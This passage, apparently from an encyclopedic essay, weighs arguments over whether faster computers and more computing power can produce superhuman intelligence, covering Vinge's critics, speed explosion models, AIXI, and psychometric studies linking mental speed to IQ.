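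After asking about the dog, Vinge added in brackets that the result might be different if the dog's mind were "cleverly rewired" and then run at high speed. Walsh left this out when he adapted the example. The full example shows that speed is of little use to a mind with the wrong structure, not that speed is irrelevant, and it suggests that speed may be very useful once somebody corrects the structure. Computers differ from dogs in this respect because programmers constantly restructure them.

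In the same paper, Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, or by about 2046 or 2056. He doubted that a runaway would follow, and the dog was one of his six arguments for this doubt. Another was diminishing returns to self-improvement. Walsh therefore meant the dog as an argument against step 4, though people often cite it against the possibility of superhuman machines.

#### Yampolskiy's replies

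The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answered each of Walsh's arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), and made three replies to the one about the dog.

One reply is that most intelligence tests have time limits, so a faster thinker would score higher. This is true of timed tests, but the gain has a ceiling. A person who could solve thirty of forty problems with unlimited time, but normally runs out of time after twenty, could rise to thirty by thinking faster, but no higher. The dog would score zero with or without a time limit. The reply shows that common measures mix speed with intelligence, which helps somewhat against Chalmers's stipulation, but it does not answer the claim about structure.

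Yampolskiy also wrote that the argument is only speculation until someone can run an accurately simulated digital dog at high speed. He thought a dog might learn to play decent chess given thousands of years, because its brain is a neural network much like ours. He said that trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and that people with severe learning disabilities have acquired complex skills through longer training and different methods. He answered the objection that dogs lack the brain structures that language requires by citing reports of people who had lost most of their brain tissue and could still think almost normally.

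Yampolskiy is right that the dog argument rests on intuition, but the opposing view does too, and his evidence gives it only limited support. The patients with missing tissue had human brains, shaped by human genes and by growing up among human speakers. Their recovery shows that a human brain can rearrange its work, but it doesn't show that a dog's brain could do work no dog's brain has ever done. His examples of training concern teaching rather than speed. If the digital dog ran a million times faster than its trainer and had one lesson a day, it would wait about 2,700 years of its own time between lessons. To give it a thousand years of useful schooling, the experimenters would have to speed up the trainer too, or simulate one. Yampolskiy also considered the possibility that a dog would need millions of years of evolution to reach a human level. But evolution changes the brain's structure,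 so a dog that reached that level by evolving would support Vinge's remark about rewiring.

His last reply uses the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if sped up. This is the best of the three replies because it describes a real change in what a machine can do: the faster machine can keep up with a conversation. But the example assumes that a speech recognition program already exists. The slow 286 could run that program on a recording and eventually produce the same transcript, while a fast 286 without the program could not recognise speech at all. The comparison is a good answer to someone who thinks that speed never matters, but it does not resolve the dog example, because the dog has no chess program to run.

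Yampolskiy's earlier work was close to Walsh's position. In a passage from 2015 that he reprinted in his reply, he wrote that almost any system performs better with more memory or a faster processor, but that this does not make it better at improving itself. He thought that would require new algorithms. He disagreed with Walsh mainly about how likely machines are to find them.

#### Representations and brain emulation

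Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) gave two short answers to the dog argument in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that equals or exceeds people at a wide variety of mental tasks.) One was that a machine with powerful mental representations, meaning better ways of organising what it knows, might quickly surpass people in quality of thought as well as speed. That is reasonable to expect of a machine with such representations, but representations are part of the software. In giving this answer, they therefore accepted that a faster dog is still a dog, but denied that machines have to resemble dogs.

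They also answered that the possibility of brain emulation further undermines the argument. An emulation is a simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. If engineers could emulate a human brain, they would start with a structure that already plays chess and proves theorems, and running it faster would give a fast human being. This is a strong reply to Walsh's version, in which the sped-up mind starts below the human level, but it does not answer Vinge's, because a sped-up emulation is only weakly superhuman. Vinge used the dog to ask whether such a mind could ever become strongly superhuman.

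### The missing software

Critics who make the software claim say that AI lacks the right algorithm, and that a graph of hardware performance cannot show when somebody will find it. This claim is the most damaging to Vinge because it denies the unstated premise of step 2, that the software will be ready at about the same time as the hardware. Without that premise, the dates in step 6 are unsupported.

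Chalmers held this view as well as the conceptual one. He thought the history of AI suggested that software was the biggest bottleneck, and he judged in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He therefore called hardware extrapolation "not a good guide". He cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 2005 had doubted both extrapolation from hardware and any estimate measured in decades. He also noted that Yudkowsky, whose 1996 article relied on hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, had since marked it "obsolete" and no longer endorsed the date or the argument.

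The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had made the case at much greater length in 2000, in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay on the website Edge. One belief he attacked was that Moore's law would improve the quality of computer systems along with the quantity of computing. He called it the "Great Shame" of his field that programmers did not write much better software as computers got much faster. He also described a reverse Moore's law, in which programs grow slower and more bloated until they use up the improvement in hardware. This is also known as Wirth's law. *Anticipating the singularity* (2008), a blog post on a talk by an Intel speaker, cites the law as saying that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster.

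Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990 it took about an hour. Ten years later, on a laptop that was far faster in every respect, it had to run overnight. He gave several reasons for results like this:

- The work often grows faster than the amount of data. A program that compares every file with every other does a hundred times as many comparisons when the number of files goes up tenfold, so on a computer ten times faster it still takes ten times as long.
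- Different parts of a machine improve at different rates. In his own case, the size of hard disks had grown faster than the speed of the connection to them.
- Large programs contain old code, and programmers spend more and more effort on small incompatibilities between pieces written for different purposes.
- Rapid improvement in hardware puts programmers under pressure to release new versions quickly, so they leave problems for their successors.

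The scaling problem can be much worse than in the example of the files. Suppose that adding one item to a problem doubles the work, as it does for a program that has to check every possible combination of items. If a computer can handle forty items in an hour, a computer a thousand times faster can handle fifty in the same time. If speed doubles every two years, those ten extra items take twenty years of progress. *Anticipating the singularity* makes the general point that better hardware only delays the failure of a badly scaling algorithm. Programmers can often avoid this problem by accepting a good answer instead of the best one, and Walsh acknowledged that much of AI consists of finding such shortcuts. But these shortcuts are improvements in software, so the critics can count them in their favour.

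Lanier saw "no evidence" that Moore's law was steep enough to overcome all these problems without new intellectual achievements. He also rejected the idea that software might improve itself by something like natural selection. He argued that people who expect computers to become smart as they become fast need some such mechanism, because speed does not supply one. In 2000 he wrote that more than ten years of work on this approach had produced some impressive isolated results but had not made software in general any better. Vinge put some hope in the approach in 2005, when he mentioned programs that vary and compete.

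Most of Lanier's evidence comes from ordinary commercial software. It shows that faster hardware does not automatically produce better programs, since the hardware improved enormously and his index took longer. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a word processor may be slow due to twenty years of old code, which tells us little about how hard it is to write a program that learns. Lanier conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved, and those were the programs on his list closest to what people mean by intelligence.

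#### Allen and Greaves

Mark Greaves and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen made the software claim most systematically in 2011. *The Singularity Isn't Near* names both Vinge and Kurzweil at the start but mainly responds to Kurzweil's date of 2045. As AI Impacts outlines it in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the argument begins with the premise that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get that software, scientists could come to understand the brain in detail, engineers could duplicate a brain, or AI researchers could build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought each of these unlikely by 2045.

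They gave the same reason, which they called the *complexity brake*, for the first and last of these. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to get further, so progress slows. They also argued that duplicating the brain would take more than a scan of its wiring. They compared such a scan to a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they thought the diagram insufficient for simulating flight, because a programmer would also have to know how the parts work together.

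The argument's conclusion follows if all three ways fail, but its claims about rates are weak. As AI Impacts pointed out, Allen and Greaves described progress as slow and the distance as long without measuring either, so a reader cannot tell whether slow progress would cover the distance by a particular year. Other experts disagreed with them about both. The bird analogy is also open to a reply in the case of building from scratch, since engineers built aircraft without first understanding how the parts of a bird work together. Similarly, an AI researcher may not need a theory of human cognition to write a program that does the tasks people do.

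#### Why hardware might still matter

The software claim is empirical, and some people who knew the field believed nearly the opposite. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI machines tend to improve at the same pace as researchers get access to faster hardware. If he was right, the hardware trend is a fair guide to progress in AI, even though hardware is not intelligence, because the software tends to follow.

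Walsh himself supplied some evidence for this. He wrote that recent advances in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had come largely from bigger data sets and deeper networks. These need more processing power, which researchers had turned to graphics chips to get. He quoted Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the method, who said that earlier neural networks had not broken records in speech recognition because "they were not big enough". Walsh's point was that the networks had not improved their own learning algorithms, which people still had to do by hard work. That is a fair argument against runaway self-improvement, but it does not support the claim that hardware was never the bottleneck, because LeCun attributed the earlier networks' limits to their size.

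A lack of software can also turn into a lack of hardware. *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008), a blog post about the same *IEEE Spectrum* issue in which Pinker's remark appeared, describes an argument by Eric Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist, that evolution compressed a huge amount of information into the structure of our brains and genes, and that AI researchers would somehow have to replicate this. The post adds that a very crude estimate of the computing power that evolution used leads to a pessimistic forecast. Although this argument is pessimistic about dates, the difficulty of the software is measured in computing power. If a large enough search can produce the right program, then every improvement in hardware makes the search faster.

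A large enough fall in the cost of computing could have large effects even if computers never did anything new. In *Singularity review repost*, the economist John Quiggin considered two possible results of a thousandfold improvement over twenty years. Computers might do mostly the same things as before, very fast and at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to economic growth would dwindle to nothing. Or digital methods might take over one part of the economy after another, and each part would then improve as fast as computers do. Neither outcome requires computers to be more intelligent. Quiggin was not persuaded that the Singularity was near, but he refused to rule out the second outcome.

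### Years of experience

In the same passage as the dog example, Walsh also claimed that intelligence, at least in humans, depends on many years of experience and training. He doubted that we could "short circuit" this in silicon by raising the clock speed. A newborn child, unlike a dog, has the right kind of brain for chess but still cannot play it, and nobody expects to fix this by making the child think faster.

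How serious this is for Vinge depends on where the experience comes from. Take a machine that runs a million times faster than a person and needs the equivalent of a twenty-year education. If it can learn everything from stored text, recordings and simulations, it needs

20 years ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 10½ minutes.

If a sped-up mind has to learn by dealing with people, growing crops or waiting for the results of experiments, it still needs twenty years of outside time to gain twenty years of experience, and the extra speed mostly gives it longer to wait. Hutter described such an agent, which speeds up while the world around it does not, as deprived of information.

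Most real skills are probably somewhere in between. A surgeon learns anatomy from books and other things from patients. Walsh conceded part of this when he wrote that machines now learn more quickly and from bigger data sets, and that faster computers will certainly help people build AI. Owners can also copy their machines, which Yampolskiy listed among the reasons AI might improve quickly. Every new surgeon has to train for years, but once one machine has learned the skill, a thousand copies can have it too. The claim about experience is therefore much stronger for the first machine to acquire an ability than for later ones.

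If true, this objection would most weaken the part of step 4 in which intelligent machines create more intelligent successors at ever shorter intervals. Suppose that each new design needs two years of real-world experience before it can design the next. The interval between generations could not fall below two years, however fast the machines think. Five generations would take at least ten years, and human observers would have time to see what was happening. Copying may not help, because each generation has a new design and may not be able to use what the previous one learned. If it can, the interval could shrink. Walsh did not discuss this possibility or estimate how much experience a machine would need.

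### How much Vinge relied on speed

The simplest argument these critics attack is that computers are getting faster, faster computers are more intelligent, and computers will therefore overtake people. The objection defeats this argument because the conceptual claim that speed is not intelligence rules out the second premise by definition, and the example of a sped-up dog mind makes that premise implausible even to people who reject the definition.

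Vinge did not equate faster processing with greater intelligence, as his distinction between weak and strong superhumanity shows. Later defenders do not need that premise either. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in defending the idea of an intelligence explosion, expressly declined to assume that Moore's law would continue, that hardware determines progress in software, or that faster computers necessarily mean faster "thought".

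Vinge based his forecast "largely" on hardware, so the software claim still challenges his dates, even though the dog example does not undermine his concept of superintelligence. The critics are also right that step 4 does not explain how extra speed would produce strongly superhuman minds. Someone could fill this gap by showing that more computing power helps people or machines find better software.

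Chalmers was sympathetic to Vinge's argument, but he agreed that speed is not intelligence and thought software was the bottleneck. He gave up Vinge's dates and his reliance on hardware, yet still expected superintelligence unless some disaster or decision prevented it. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half. He thought that machines more intelligent than any human would follow within decades of human-level AI, and that machines far beyond human intelligence might take only years more.

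## The case that speed and computing power can be enough

Someone can accept that speed is not intelligence and still hold that enough speed would lead to it. People have made three arguments for this, which differ greatly in strength. The first is that fast machines that design other machines might build ever faster ones at ever shorter intervals. The second is that a human-level mind with a great deal of time might work out how to become a better kind of mind. The third is that a large enough computer might not need insight because it could try every possibility.

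### The speed explosion

Yudkowsky summarized the speed explosion argument in a few lines on the Extropians list in November 1996, and Hanson (1996) quoted them in his reply, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. Yudkowsky argued that computing power doubles every two years, and that once machines do the research, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. It therefore becomes infinite four years after the machines reach human equivalence. The next day Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, announced a web essay with a longer version.

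The four years are the sum of the series that Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 1998, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. The total time for n doublings is

T(n) = 2 + 1 + ½ + … + 2/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years.

After ten doublings, the researchers think roughly a thousand times as fast as at the start, and a day and a half of the four years remains. After twenty, they think a million times as fast, and two minutes remain.

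This result depends on four assumptions:

- Every doubling takes the same amount of subjective work. If each took one and a half times as much as the one before, the series would still converge, but to eight years. If each took twice as much, every doubling would take two calendar years, and the machines would only keep up the old pace.
- The researchers never wait for a factory to make a chip or for an experiment to finish.
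- Nothing in physics limits the speed of a computer.
- A faster computer speeds up the researchers' thinking by the same factor, which parallel hardware does only if programmers can divide the work of a single mind.

Physical limits rule out the infinity, but they may be far off. Chalmers thought it unlikely that human processing is even close to what physics allows. Hutter called this the most compelling argument for a singularity. He noted that, if it is valid, Moore's law implies its own breakdown, because progress would become enormously faster than the law predicts, whereas people usually expect progress to slow down.

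In the passage Hanson quoted, Yudkowsky also claimed that this growth could provide enough computing power for any task, however badly the task scales, without any gain in "smartness". Hanson began his reply with "Computer power does not equal smartness." With infinitely many doublings, Yudkowsky would be right about any task that a known program can finish, but with a finite number he is wrong about tasks in which each extra item doubles the work.

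In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) called the series only an illustration, because nothing justified extending the doubling time forever or assuming that machine researchers would have exactly human abilities and the same doubling time as people. Hanson (1998) replied under the same title that the series was still by far the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's web pages. Yudkowsky later wrote on his own site that the kind of Singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law.

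He also doubted that faster computers helped human chip designers much. In the blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from 2018, and did not expect chips to start improving ten times as fast. Damien Sullivan had made a related point in 1998, in the posts by Finney and colleagues. Engineers already used each chip to design the next, and this loop had produced only exponential growth, so he saw no reason why a further step in it should be explosive. Both examples are weak evidence against the speed explosion, because the engineers have faster tools but don't think faster.

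#### Solomonoff's growing community of machines

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, had already published a version of the argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Chalmers and Hutter both credit him with the speed explosion, but in his model the number of machine scientists grows, and no machine has to think faster. Cheaper computing lets people buy more machine scientists, and a larger community of scientists makes computing cheaper sooner.

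He wrote this as two equations:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on machine scientists. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of constant size would double x every four years, which gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17. Together the equations imply

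dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so a community twice the size grows four times as fast. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's series, and c reaches infinity in finite time.

If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices would buy machines equal to the whole human community, and c reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21½. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the runaway take only about five times as long.

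Solomonoff guessed that in 1985 hardware with the computing power of one brain cost ten million dollars, and that the price would halve every four years. At that rate, ten thousand such machines would cost a hundred million dollars after forty years. If people kept spending ten million a year after that, R would be 0.1 and the infinity would follow in 11 years. He did not take the infinity literally, since in science it usually means that the equations no longer apply, but he thought that scientific capacity could very probably grow at least a hundredfold in that time. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Several new technologies were in sight in 1985, but he admitted that he had only faith, based on past performance, that others would follow them.

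This model fits the hardware of the last twenty years better than Yudkowsky's does, because it needs cheaper operations, not faster clocks. Its second equation is more doubtful. It implies that doubling the number of scientists halves the time it takes for the price of computing to halve, and Hanson objected in 1998 that past growth in the number of researchers had no such effect. Solomonoff expected machines to do better than people. In an afterthought to the paper, he argued that multiplying a machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n, because the parts of one large machine could share all their information, whereas human scientists have to communicate through the narrow channel of language. This is a reasonable conjecture, but he had no measurements to support it.

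#### Faster and more intelligent at once

Chalmers combined the speed explosion with Good's intelligence explosion. If each machine needs two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, then each generation takes half as much calendar time as the last, as in Yudkowsky's schedule. Both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four calendar years.

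He pointed out that the two explosions are logically independent. If each generation is twice as fast but no more intelligent, the result is Yudkowsky's series. If each is 10% more intelligent but no faster, intelligence still grows without limit, though slowly. A hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 49 generations (1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107), or 98 years at two years per generation.

Extra speed removes nearly all of those 98 years, even if computers soon reach a physical speed limit. If they can never run more than about a thousand times faster than at the start, they reach that limit after ten generations, in just under four years. The other 39 generations then take about 17 hours each, or four weeks in total. The combined argument therefore does not require infinite speed.

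The argument requires each generation to be 10% more intelligent than the last, which speed cannot guarantee. Chalmers considered the case where the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above its starting value, however quickly the generations arrived. He answered that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. That is probably true, but those effects would come mostly from speed.

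### A fast mind that can improve itself

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster, which is roughly Vinge's weak superhumanity. A *collective superintelligence* is made up of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation in many general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind, and the quality of its thinking is vastly better.

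Bostrom claimed that any one of these could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. He estimated that a human-like mind running ten thousand times faster than a brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and that one running a million times faster could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Because his claim concerns what such a mind could build, it is compatible with Chalmers's stipulation that a faster mind is not, as such, a more intelligent one. It is also compatible with Vinge's remark that sped-up uploads would not become much greater within themselves, since Vinge was describing uploads that keep their original design.

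Yudkowsky had used a more general argument of this kind in 1998. He asked whether, in a million or a billion years, the world would look to people today as if it had gone through a Singularity. Anyone who answers yes already believes that minds like ours can bring one about, and disagrees with him only about how long it would take. But minds a million times faster than ours could do a million years of thinking in one year. This is a good reply to someone who thinks superhuman intelligence is possible but necessarily far off. However, faster thinking would not supply the experience of the outside world that people would gain in those million years.

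The same reasoning fails for a dog because a dog can't design minds, however fast it thinks. It can't study its own brain, learn what others have found out about brains, or write a program. People can do all of these things, slowly and not very well, so extra time would let them make more progress. Somebody else would have to do the clever rewiring that Vinge imagined for the dog, but a fast human-level mind might eventually learn to rewire itself.

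It is uncertain whether a sped-up human mind could design a mind better than itself. Chalmers thought there was some reason to believe that humans are at a "takeoff point" for abilities such as programming, meaning we can create systems that are better at them than we are. He also listed our falling short of that point as a possible obstacle to a singularity. If humans fall just short of being able to improve on their own design, a sped-up human would fall equally short, though it could spend far longer trying.

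#### Brain emulation

Brain emulation is the clearest case in which speed matters in its own right, because engineers would get the software by scanning and copying a brain, without first having to understand how it worked or discover the right algorithm. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers argued that brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI without much theoretical understanding. That understanding could come later, once researchers could easily experiment on the emulation.

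An emulated scientist could run such experiments on copies. For example, the scientist could alter how one copy stores memories, let it study a difficult subject for a year and compare the result with an unaltered copy. If each trial depends on the result of the last, a scientist working at human speed can run ten in a decade. At a thousand times human speed, a trial takes less than nine hours, and the scientist can run ten thousand in a decade. The scientist does not need to know in advance which changes will help, as long as the comparison shows it afterwards. If improvements are common enough for this kind of search to find them, speed would produce a better mind through trial and error.

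Emulation would not be enough by itself. Chalmers called a method of making minds *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent minds. He thought machine learning was probably extendible. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at reproducing does not give people more intelligent children. Emulation is not obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy of an average brain is an average mind. To get beyond the human level, emulations would have to modify themselves or learn enough about thinking to build something else. He expected that running them on faster hardware or in large clusters could greatly shorten this work.

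Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested that emulation might take only decades. Chalmers was sceptical. In the 2012 reply he allowed until the end of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure of neurons and brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. These estimates were rough, as he admitted, and deliberately cautious. If they are even close to right, emulation will come far too late to support Vinge's date of 2030.

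#### Competition for computing power

Hutter described another way more computing power might produce better minds, without anyone planning them. In a simulated society, members could easily copy and modify themselves, and would compete for computing power. Those that acquired the most and used it best would spread. Hutter expected this competition to make individuals more intelligent if the computing power available to each kept growing. If the total were fixed, he thought an intelligence explosion implausible, even with better algorithms. Critics who think the whole problem is software would have to reject this claim. Hutter didn't prove it, but it is reasonable, because even a better algorithm needs hardware to run on.

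### Exhaustive search and AIXI

A large enough computer can solve some problems without insight. A student could write a chess program in an afternoon that uses only the rules of the game. With enough computing power, it could follow every possible line of play to the end and then work backwards. It would mark a position as a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent, as a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent, and as a draw otherwise. When it got back to the present position, it would have found a perfect move.

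No computer could finish running it. A player has about thirty legal moves at each turn, so looking ten turns ahead (five for each player) means checking 30¹⁰, or roughly 600 trillion, lines of play. A computer that checked a billion billion lines a second would finish in less than a millisecond. Looking twenty turns ahead would take the same computer about eleven thousand years, and many games last eighty turns. Hutter supposed there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect player of the board game Go. He added that it is easy to design a game too large for any computer the accessible universe could hold.

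AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, applies this kind of exhaustive search to a world whose rules it does not know. It receives observations and rewards, and before each action it goes through these steps:

1. Consider every computer program that might be producing the observations and rewards, and discard those that disagree with what has happened so far.
2. Give each remaining program a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight.
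3. For every possible plan, work out the total reward it would earn if each program were the true one, and average these totals by weight.
4. Take the first action of the best plan, observe the result and start again.

AIXI's weights favour simple explanations. Suppose a light has alternated between red and green for a hundred days. A short program that makes it alternate for ever fits this record. A program that makes it alternate for a hundred days and then stay red also fits, but it has to store the number of days. If this takes ten more bits, AIXI gives the second program about a thousandth of the weight of the first.

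None of these steps contains any knowledge of chess, physics or language, and the whole definition fits in a few lines of mathematics. If Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, on which AIXI scores highest, is right, unlimited computing power and a very short program are in theory enough for the greatest possible intelligence. This is a serious answer to anyone who believes that no amount of calculation could be intelligence.

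We can learn little from AIXI about machines that people can build. It must consider infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing the next observation. No general method can identify all of these, so even an extremely fast computer can only approximate AIXI. Unlimited calculation also cannot replace experience. Before its first observation, AIXI can rely only on the weights, which depend on the programming language its designer uses to measure program length.

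A related method called Levin search, after the mathematician Leonid Levin, shows how much computing power it takes to replace an insight. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check. The computer runs all possible programs side by side and gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. If some program of l bits finds the answer in t seconds, the search needs at most about

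t × 2ˡ⁺¹ seconds.

A blind search for a 40-bit program that takes one second to run would take about 70,000 years, or 25 days on a computer a million times faster. For a 100-bit program, which is about as long as a dozen characters of text, the faster computer would still need about 80 quadrillion years. A person who supplies ten bits of the program in advance saves as much time as a thousandfold increase in speed. Useful programs are usually thousands or millions of bits long, so blind search cannot find them unless something else supplies nearly all of the structure.

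Practical AI lies between blind search and programs that people design line by line. The AI researcher Richard Sutton concluded from the field's history that general methods that make good use of computing power are the most effective in the long run. His conclusion rests on experience and does not follow from the mathematics of AIXI.

### The missing starting point

All these arguments need a feasible starting program that can benefit from more speed. Exhaustive search and AIXI have short programs, but no machine can finish running them. Brain emulation requires a scan and a simulation that nobody knows how to make. Yudkowsky's and Chalmers's examples start with machines that can already do research.

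Solomonoff listed a series of milestones on the way to his runaway and called one of them, a general theory of problem solving, the most critical bottleneck. The theory would cover learning, forming new concepts and storing information in a useful way. He thought it might take anything from one to fifty years, with two to twenty-five much more likely, and complained that too few people were working on it because commercial success had drawn graduate students into applications. His hardware estimates were much more definite because he could extend a price trend, and he had no such trend for the theory.

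Another of Solomonoff's milestones was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself. In 1985 he knew of two attempts. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which searched for useful rules of thumb, had succeeded in several fields but had not found good rules for its own operation. Faster hardware would have let both programs try more possibilities, but it is not clear that either would have found better methods. A defender of speed has to identify a program that keeps producing better results as it gets more computing power, including better ways of designing its successors. Yudkowsky's four years and Solomonoff's eleven begin only once such a program exists.

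## Mental speed and intelligence in humans and other animals

Vinge's critics and defenders agree that people and, to some degree, other animals are intelligent, so studying brains can provide evidence about speed and intelligence that doesn't depend on any future machine. Psychologists have measured whether quicker people score higher on intelligence tests, and biologists have compared human brains with those of apes, dogs and elephants.

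### How psychologists measure mental speed

In a reaction-time task, a person responds to a signal as quickly as possible. In *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, Der and Deary (2017) analysed data from a Scottish health study whose participants used a small box with a screen and five buttons. In the simple reaction time task, participants rested a finger on one button and pressed it whenever a zero appeared. In the four-choice task, they rested two fingers of each hand on four buttons and pressed the one that matched the digit on the screen. Thirty-year-olds averaged 0.29 seconds on the first task and 0.54 seconds on the second.

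In an inspection-time task, two vertical lines of clearly different lengths flash on a screen, and another image immediately covers them. The participant then decides which line was longer, with no time limit, so the task does not require quick movement. Inspection time is the shortest exposure at which the person still answers almost perfectly. In *Two Speed Factors of Visual Recognition Independently Correlated with Fluid Intelligence*, the average was about 50 milliseconds.

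That experiment also measured how fast people rotate shapes in their heads. Both kinds of speed correlated with reasoning scores, but not significantly with each other. This suggests that the brain has nothing like a single clock speed, and that a person can be quick at one mental operation and slow at another.

### How closely speed and test scores go together

A correlation of 0 means two measures have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 or −1 means one predicts the other perfectly. The correlations here are negative because higher scores go with shorter times. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

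The largest review, Sheppard and Vernon's *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (2008), covers 172 studies with 53,542 participants. *How Do People Perform an Inspection Time Task* cites Grudnik and Kranzler's meta-analysis of 92 studies of inspection time. Grudnik and Kranzler also estimated what the correlation between inspection time and intelligence would be without measurement error and with samples as varied as the general population, since error and narrow samples both tend to make correlations look weaker. Der and Deary studied a representative sample of 2,196 people aged about 30, 50 or 69.

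| Measure of speed | Source | Correlation with test score | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction time | Sheppard and Vernon | −0.22 | 5% |
| Eight-choice reaction time | Sheppard and Vernon | −0.40 | 16% |
| Simple reaction time | Der and Deary | −0.27 to −0.32 | 7–10% |
| Four-choice reaction time | Der and Deary | −0.44 to −0.53 | 19–28% |
| Inspection time | Grudnik and Kranzler | −0.30 | 9% |
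| Inspection time, corrected | Grudnik and Kranzler | −0.51 | 26% |

Mental speed and intelligence are related, but no single measure of speed accounts for more than 30% of the variation in intelligence scores. With a correlation of −0.40, people who are one standard deviation faster than average score about six IQ points higher on average.

Studies that mix age groups exaggerate the relationship between reaction time and intelligence, because older people tend to be slower and to score lower on intelligence tests. When Der and Deary pooled their three age groups, the correlation for four-choice reaction time was −0.58, stronger than in any single group.

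Time limits could also produce a correlation. The test in the Scottish study allowed ten minutes for 65 questions, so quick people may have reached more of them. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* statistically separated the effect of the time limit, and the correlation weakened only from −0.42 to −0.32, so most of it has some other explanation.

### Jensen's theory and its rivals

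People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever lies behind this pattern *general intelligence*. Arthur Jensen and others proposed that it comes largely from speed. Mental tasks consist of many small operations, so a brain that performs these operations faster should have an advantage at all of them. *Binet's Error* compares this theory to a room of computers that all run the same program on processors of different speeds.

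The theory made a fairly precise prediction, based on a regularity known as Hick's law. If a person has to choose among n equally likely signals, reaction time is approximately

RT = a + b log₂ n

Here a covers seeing the signal and moving the hand, and b is the extra time for each doubling of the number of options. If speed of thought matters, b should predict intelligence better than a does. Mashburn, Barnett and Engle (2023) report in *Processing Speed and Executive Attention as Causes of Intelligence* that a 1964 experiment on 58 people found this pattern, with a correlation of −0.39 between b and intelligence and none for raw reaction times. A 1997 study found similar correlations for b (−0.24) and for simple reaction time (−0.21), which involves no choice, but a more elaborate statistical analysis in 2017 again found b to be the better predictor.

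It is also unclear how speed would help on a question that people have plenty of time to answer. Timothy Salthouse suggested that slow thinkers may lose the result of an early step before they finish the later step that needs it. This is plausible for mental arithmetic, where people forget intermediate sums. But faster thinking would help only if forgetting did not speed up as well. If everything in the brain ran twice as fast, the sums would also fade twice as fast, and the person would be just as likely to forget them before using them.

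The main rival theory attributes general intelligence to *executive attention*, the ability to stay focused on a goal and ignore distractions. People need it to use working memory, which holds the few items they are thinking about. Mashburn and colleagues describe two studies with opposite results. In 2002, Conway and colleagues found that the attention component of working memory predicted reasoning ability but speed did not. In 2019, Frischkorn and colleagues found that speed predicted intelligence but their measures of executive control mostly did not. The two studies used different tasks to measure speed and attention, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

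Mashburn and colleagues favour attention as the explanation for the correlation between mental speed and intelligence. They point out that the correlation grows as the speed task becomes more complex. If raw speed were all that mattered, the simplest tasks should measure it best. Harder tasks demand more control of attention, so people may be fast at them partly because they concentrate well.

A third possibility is that some property of the brain makes people both faster and more intelligent. Sheppard and Vernon reported that shared genetic factors account for much of the correlation, which fits this idea but would also be expected if genes affected speed and speed affected intelligence. More direct evidence comes from Goriounova and colleagues (2018), who found in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* that people with higher IQs had neurons that produced faster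 electrical impulses and also had longer, more complex dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other cells. *Brain Anatomical Network and Intelligence* reports shorter paths between brain regions in people with higher IQs. A signal that passes through fewer junctions arrives sooner even if no neuron works any faster, so better wiring could make people faster on laboratory tests.

### Making people faster

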